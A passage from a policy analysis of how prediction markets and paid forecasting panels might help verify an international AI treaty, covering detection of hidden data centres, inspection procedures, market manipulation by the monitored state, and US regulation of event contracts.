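The plans are weakest at finding data centres that State X hasn't declared. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has matched only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked just for large sites.

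Satellites are good at detecting data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, the power needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). One automatic classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it.

The next table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with a rough estimate of how long each site would take to train a model, assuming the chips run at half their theoretical speed. Four of the eight proposals they reviewed set limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

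| H100-equivalents at the site | What an observer could see | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A huge power supply and cooling plant | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers beside a surprisingly small building | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like a hospital's | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100 | A container 12 metres long | 8 months | 64 years |

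With a limit of 10²⁶, a hidden site would have to be large to be useful, so satellites would have a reasonable chance of finding it unless State X disguised it. With a limit of 10²⁴, State X could break the agreement in under a month in a building that looks like a hospital. Power records would hardly help, because between 10,000 and 30,000 known data centres draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, as do many shops, hotels and factories.

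Disguise makes even large sites harder to find. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, though only in demanding conditions, and that mines and excavated caverns would be much easier to maintain. Secret research may be even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that such research needs relatively few chips and nothing else that takes up much space.

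Many people would nevertheless know about a hidden site. Baker and colleagues list researchers, builders, guards, maintenance crews, suppliers of chips and electricity, and the clerks who handle invoices. They propose that a state regularly send employees to an office controlled by the other side, where each could report a violation in private. All visits would last the same amount of time so that nobody could identify the informants. This is a clever way to protect staff at declared laboratories, but State X would leave the cavern's workers off the list. The inspectors could look for missing names in scientific papers and on social media, which might expose an absent researcher but probably not an absent electrician.

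A market could fill this gap, since anyone who can reach it can trade. The electrician could do so whether or not State X admits that she exists, and without understanding what the machines are for. But she could also call an anonymous tip line and say where the cavern is, so the market adds something only if she wants to be paid and has money to stake.

The gap may also shrink from State X's side. Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over some of the work of building AI, so fewer people would need to know the secret. Guards and builders would probably remain, but they have less to stake than researchers do.

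### From a price to an inspection

Inspectors need an address, which Contract B doesn't provide. The sponsor could open separate contracts for different regions, each paying if inspectors find an undeclared data centre there. But a jump in one region's price would also show State X's security service whom to question.

More contracts would also mean more false alarms. With the figures in the first example, a single contract would jump about once in 17 years. A hundred contracts, each with a 5% annual chance of a false jump, would produce about five a year. That is very few compared with the roughly 3,000 verification activities the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out each year (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). But surprise visits to suspected sites are much more limited. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine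 Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, allows at most 20 a year in each country, so false jumps could use up a quarter of the allowance.

Under the draft, the treaty's council can order such a visit on "credible information", and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. The council must decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website requires only a majority. Under either rule, a price jump with a 17% chance of reflecting a violation would probably not persuade a sceptical member, and certainly not the accused state.

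A price movement used as a private tip doesn't have to prove anything, because its purpose is to tell an intelligence agency where to look. The agency can point a satellite at the region, reread old intercepts and ask its sources, then take whatever it finds to the council. The draft cites precedents from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency used satellite images and documents from member states to investigate Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and it demanded a special inspection of North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so even good evidence doesn't guarantee an inspection.

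Baker and colleagues suggest a sequence of responses to ambiguous evidence: ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site or organisation more closely, demand more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases insist that the state switch off its AI computers while the investigation continues. A price jump alone could justify the sponsor investigating more closely itself, but not a shutdown, which would be enormously expensive and, at 17%, probably unnecessary. Even a request for an explanation has to be about something State X can explain, and it can't explain why an anonymous trader bought contracts.

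The argument from private tips is flawed because an open market is public. State X sees the price jump when the sponsor does, and may erase the records before the council meets.

### Showing a price to the accused

A chart of Contract B's price would give other governments no evidence to examine. When the American ambassador to the United Nations showed the Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962, other governments could study them and ask their own analysts about them. Governments can also question a whistleblower or check a document for signs of forgery. But if the market's sponsor doesn't know who traded, it can't tell them what the price is based on, and if it does know, it can't explain without endangering the trader.

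State X would say that somebody had manipulated the market, and the obvious suspect would be the sponsor, which set up the market, pays the subsidy and employs people who could trade in secret. Even if the sponsor were innocent, it might have no way to prove it.

A public price could also make a dispute worse before anyone has investigated. If newspapers reported a 60% chance that State X was cheating, politicians in the sponsor's country might demand that their government leave the agreement or resume large training runs. State X, expecting this, might start a run of its own. In that case, a rumour would have helped cause a real violation. Defenders of the market can reply that rumours spread anyway, and that a low price might calm people down. That's possible, though a low price can also reflect good concealment.

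The sponsor's own officials might not act on the price either, since American agencies made so little use of their analysts' forecasts. A leader reluctant to confront State X can dismiss an anonymous trade more easily than a photograph.

### Conditional markets

A monitor who can make only a few inspections might ask the narrower question of whether inspectors will find a violation if they visit a particular site. A conditional contract pays $1 if they visit this year and find one, and nothing if they visit and don't. If they don't visit, traders get their money back, as in the random audits described earlier. The price should then approximate the chance that inspectors find a violation, given that they visit.

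The price can mislead an official about what a visit would achieve. Suppose that in one year out of ten, the sponsor intercepts messages that point to a secret run at the site. It always inspects in such a year and finds a violation 60% of the time. It makes only one routine visit across the other nine years, with a 2% chance of finding anything. Traders can't see the messages, so they price the contract at 31 cents, the average for the two visits. An official who doesn't know about the messages might think that ordering a visit this year would have a 31% chance of exposing a violation, but if there are no messages this year, the chance is 2%.

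The same mistake could lead a government to the wrong policy. Suppose conditional prices imply a 20% chance of a violation next year if the sponsor doubles its inspections, and 5% if it doesn't. Because the sponsor is likely to double inspections when it already suspects State X, inspections could appear to encourage cheating even if they don't. DARPA's cancelled market would have had this problem too, because it invited the same kind of comparison between policies.

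Conditional contracts also give State X a cheap way to avoid inspection. If the sponsor inspects whenever the price is above 50 cents, State X can sell until the price falls to 40. The sponsor then doesn't inspect, so the exchange cancels the trades and State X gets its money back. Under Contract B, State X at least risks losing its stake if the panel finds the violation.

Random audits would solve both problems, because neither the sponsor's suspicions nor the price would influence which visits counted. But inspections are scarce, so each site would have only a small chance of a visit. If that chance were 5%, State X would expect to lose only about $8,800 by pushing the price from 90% to 10% in the usual $100,000 market, even if inspectors who visited would find the violation nine times out of ten. The insider's expected profit would be just as small.

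## What could lawfully be run, and in what form

In the United States, anyone who offers event contracts to the general public must register as an exchange with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The Commission approved one new set of rules in November 2026 and another on 4 December, and neither has taken effect yet. They should allow Contract A and possibly Contract B, but they permit little trading by insiders.

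### The rule of 4 December

The Commodity Exchange Act lets the Commission block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or anything unlawful under federal or state law, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2011 the Commission turned this power into a flat ban on exchanges listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" one of these categories (eCFR). According to the law firm Cahill, the ban didn't define the categories, and nearly every attempt to apply it caused a dispute. In 2023 the Commission blocked Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress, and it lost in court a year later. It dropped its appeal in May 2025, after the change of president (Mayer Brown, 2026).

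EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) describes the replacement, which does not ban any contract automatically. The Commission must begin a review within 10 days of a contract's listing and send the exchange its objections by day 15. The exchange can respond with changes or safeguards by day 30, and the Commission can issue a final order by day 90. If it issues none, the contract may stay on the market. The Commission expects to reject nearly all contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war.

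The rule takes effect 60 days after it appears in the Federal Register, so the 2011 ban remains in force until at least February 2027.

The Commission probably won't review most contracts. According to Macey and Enriques, exchanges listed about 220 in all of 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026.

To decide whether a contract involves war or a crime, the Commission will look at the event that determines the payment. CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the June proposal behind the rule, treats a contract on whether Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz as involving war, but not a contract on how much oil passes through the strait, even though fighting there would affect that amount. The final rule keeps this test, though it may not keep every example from the proposal.

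### How Contracts A and B would fare

The table applies the June reasoning to contracts that a monitor might want.

| The contract pays if | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A laboratory in State X releases a model above a stated score (Contract A) | Outside the five categories |
| A panel finds that State X secretly trained a model above the limit (Contract B) | Probably outside |
| State X trains a model above the limit | Unclear |
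| Middlemen smuggle banned American chips to State X | Inside, as unlawful activity |
| An American court convicts a chip smuggler by a given date | Outside |
| State X's forces carry out a strike that no human approved | Inside, as war |
| State X's main data centre is still running on 31 December | Inside, as war, unless the wording excludes an attack |

Contract A pays on a product launch, so it should be no harder to list than the AI contracts already on Kalshi.

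Contract B's panel causes most of its problems with settlement, but it may also keep the regulator from blocking the contract. One of the Commission's examples is a contract on whether Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud, is convicted by a given date. The fraud was a crime, but the contract pays on the verdict, and delivering a verdict is lawful. By the same reasoning, a contract that pays on a panel's finding doesn't involve the breach itself.

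If the contract paid on the training run directly, whether it was allowed would depend on whether the run broke American law. Federal and state laws don't normally forbid a laboratory in State X to train a model at home. However, the Constitution makes ratified treaties part of US law, and Congress might pass a statute to carry out an AI agreement. Opponents of the contract could then argue that the run was unlawful.

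The Commission proposed to read "war" as including a single attack by an army or an organised group, but not routine deployments or exercises. Secretly training a model for the army therefore wouldn't count as war. A contract on whether State X honours the understanding about humans in military decisions probably would involve war, because a breach would normally happen during an attack.

The last row of the table follows an example about Iran's uranium enrichment plants. The Commission said a contract on whether the plants still work on a given date involves war, because bombing could stop them. The contract's writer can avoid this by naming the peaceful causes that count, such as demolition under a diplomatic deal. It is less clear how the Commission would treat a contract on whether State X's supposed weather centre draws more than 200 megawatts. Electricity use is a measurement, like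 the flow of oil, but bombing the data centre would cut its use to zero and so could settle the contract.

If Contract B did fall into one of the five categories, the Commission would probably reject it. The Commission weighs a contract's value for hedging and discovering prices against the risks of manipulation, unreliable settlement and misuse of confidential information, and the strain on the exchange's compliance staff. Contract B might provide useful information, but almost every other factor weighs against it, and a monitor wants it largely because it might tempt people to misuse confidential information. Even outside the five categories, the Act requires exchanges to avoid easily manipulated contracts.

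### Bills in Congress

On 19 November the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, the first prediction market bill to clear either chamber, according to Grigera Naón's *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (2026). It would stop exchanges from offering contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death. Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026) reports that the bill passed by voice vote and now goes to the House.

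The bill would forbid contracts that "expressly" refer to war, which is a different test from the Commission's. A clause voiding the data centre contract after an act of war might satisfy the Commission but break the new law by mentioning war. Listing only the peaceful causes would be safer. Contracts A and B as worded don't mention any of the forbidden subjects. The bill covers only exchanges registered with the Commission, so it would not directly affect Polymarket's international exchange.

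Federal law already forbids government employees to trade futures or swaps for personal gain using non-public information from their jobs. In January 2026, after the Maduro bets, Representative Ritchie Torres proposed a broader ban on officials' trading in contracts about government action. Neither chamber had passed a bill of this kind when the Senate voted on the DEATH BETS Act. Such a law would help protect the sponsor's own secrets, but it would not attract people who know State X's secrets.

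### Whether a sponsor may invite foreign insiders

The Commission's November rule will make it harder for insiders to hide. From 29 January 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). The rule applies to certain "fully collateralized" contracts, in which traders deposit everything they could lose, according to the Commission's announcement, carried in *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (Crowdfund Insider, 2026). Contracts A and B, as described here, work that way, so the exchange would have the name of any engineer in State X who traded them.

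Exchanges also look for insiders themselves. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it opened more than that in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Its staff search social media and employment records for links between a trader and an event. They also match traders' names against lists of paid campaign workers, which Kalshi says has prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading. Mayer Brown notes that the Commission's enforcement division issued an advisory on prediction markets in February, after an exchange closed two cases of alleged trading on non-public information. If Kalshi applied the same methods to Contract B, it would try to identify the engineer and block her trade, so better enforcement reduces what a monitor can learn about secrets from an exchange.

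American law doesn't forbid people to trade just because they know more than others. Macey and Enriques explain that in securities law a trader is liable if she breaches a duty of confidence to the information's owner, and they want the Commission to apply the same principle to prediction markets. Under that principle, an analyst who works out from satellite photographs that the weather centre is training models could trade freely, but the engineer who works there almost certainly owes her employer a duty of confidence. No American case seems to have decided whether that duty counts when the secret is a breach of an agreement with the United States. A judge might well refuse to enforce it, but a cautious exchange wouldn't rely on that.

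If the Commission followed Macey and Enriques in excluding contracts that strongly tempt people to reveal confidences, it would reject Contract B even though the panel's finding is lawful. They model this exclusion on life insurance law, which lets a woman insure her husband's life but not a stranger's. Insuring a stranger would give her a reason to want him dead, so the law refuses to recognise the policy even if she does him no harm.

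A private company that openly invited the engineer to trade would take a serious risk, because the Commodity Exchange Act also punishes people who wilfully induce others to break it. An American intelligence agency is in a stronger position, because the Espionage Act protects American secrets and the agencies have legal authority to pay foreigners for information about their own governments.

That authority doesn't obviously allow an agency to run a public exchange, or excuse a private operator that runs one for it. In the 1990s the Commission's staff let the Iowa Electronic Markets operate without registering, but these were academic markets with a limit of $500 per trader, far below the $219,700 that the insider in the earlier example staked. There seems to be no public precedent for a market meant to attract another country's insiders, and a sponsor would probably need an act of Congress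 to run one openly. Such an act could protect the insider only from American prosecutors, and she might still face an espionage charge in State X.

### Four designs

A sponsor has four main designs to choose from.

| Design | Who can take part | What they can win | Who sees the price or forecast | Which law applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public real-money market | People who pass identity checks, except insiders | Whatever other traders or a subsidy will pay | Everyone, including State X | Commodity Exchange Act and the exchange's rules |
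| Classified market in points | Government staff with clearances | A high ranking | Cleared staff | Secrecy law and agency rules |
| Paid panel in a forecasting tournament | People the sponsor selects | A fee, perhaps with a bonus for accuracy | The sponsor, unless it publishes | Mainly ordinary contract law |
| Subsidised anonymous market for foreigners | Anyone abroad who can reach it | Up to about $220,000 on Contract B | Everyone, unless the sponsor hides it | No clear American legal basis; State X's criminal law |

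A public real-money market can gather news, rumours and the work of people who study State X's AI industry from outside. It suits Contract A, and a sponsor could pay a market maker to keep trading active on questions that don't interest gamblers. Its main weakness for Contract B is that it excludes the people who know the secret. If one of them manages to trade anyway, State X also sees the price move.

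Low prices can also overstate the probability of an event. Macey and Enriques cite a study of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, which found that low-priced ones paid out substantially less often than their prices implied. If Contract B followed this pattern, a price of 5 cents would overstate the chance of a finding, even with no manipulation. The sponsor could correct for this bias with a long record of similar contracts, but no such record exists for Contract B.

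A classified market can use intercepted messages, agents' reports and satellite images that no outsider will see. Because the traders win only points, the market should avoid both the Commodity Exchange Act and the ban on officials' trading for gain. The agencies could also settle Contract B themselves, by deciding in secret whether they now believe that State X cheated, using intelligence they would never show to a panel. Traders would then be predicting their own agencies' opinion, which could be wrong, but the sponsor's need to protect a source would no longer make an analyst who had seen good evidence lose.

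A classified market's chief weakness is that it can draw only on information the agencies have already collected. Compartments would also keep some of that information out of the price. If only six people are cleared for a source, the sponsor could poll them instead, asking each for a probability and showing the average to the few officials cleared to see it. The agencies would also have to use the results, which they seldom did with their earlier classified market.

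A paid panel can include skilled forecasters, AI specialists, and people who know State X well, such as former employees of its chip suppliers, as long as they can lawfully share what they know. Panellists can also explain their forecasts. If a forecaster raises her estimate because a power company has ordered unusual transformers, the sponsor can check the order. State X can't change the panel's forecast by trading, although it can plant false evidence or try to recruit a panellist.

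A prize for the best Brier score encourages forecasters to exaggerate, even though the score itself rewards honesty. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that an event has an 80% chance, and the sponsor offers $10,000 for the best score on that one question. If they all report 80%, they tie and get $100 each. If one of them reports 100% instead, she wins the whole prize when the event happens, so her expected winnings are $8,000. The sponsor can avoid this incentive by paying a fixed fee, or a bonus that depends only on each forecaster's own score.

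The panel would be fairly cheap. The sponsor's expected loss on Contract B, at most about $32,500, would pay only six forecasters $5,000 each, while its maximum loss, $230,300, would pay 46. Even six people, perhaps with help from AI forecasters, could answer hundreds of questions a year. The panel's main weakness is that it can't discover a secret training run that leaves no evidence in public or in its members' own experience.

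Only the subsidised anonymous market is designed to reach the engineer inside the secret programme. It could also reach the technician who has noticed the electricity use, and she may be more willing to trade. But because traders don't give their names, the sponsor can't keep State X out, and State X can suppress the price, plant false signals and watch for leaks. This is the design's main weakness, and hiding the price would solve only part of the problem.

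Moving the market abroad wouldn't solve the legal problem either. With Hanson's market maker, the American sponsor would be on the other side of every trade. The Commodity Exchange Act generally allows only institutions and individuals with more than $10 million in investments to trade swaps outside a registered exchange, so an engineer with $10,000 in savings would not qualify. Sanctions could also make the payments illegal, since the sponsor wouldn't know whether it was paying someone in a sanctioned organisation. An intelligence agency might get permission for this, or fund a foreign organisation to run the market in secret, but traders would then have to trust an unknown operator with their money and possibly their lives.
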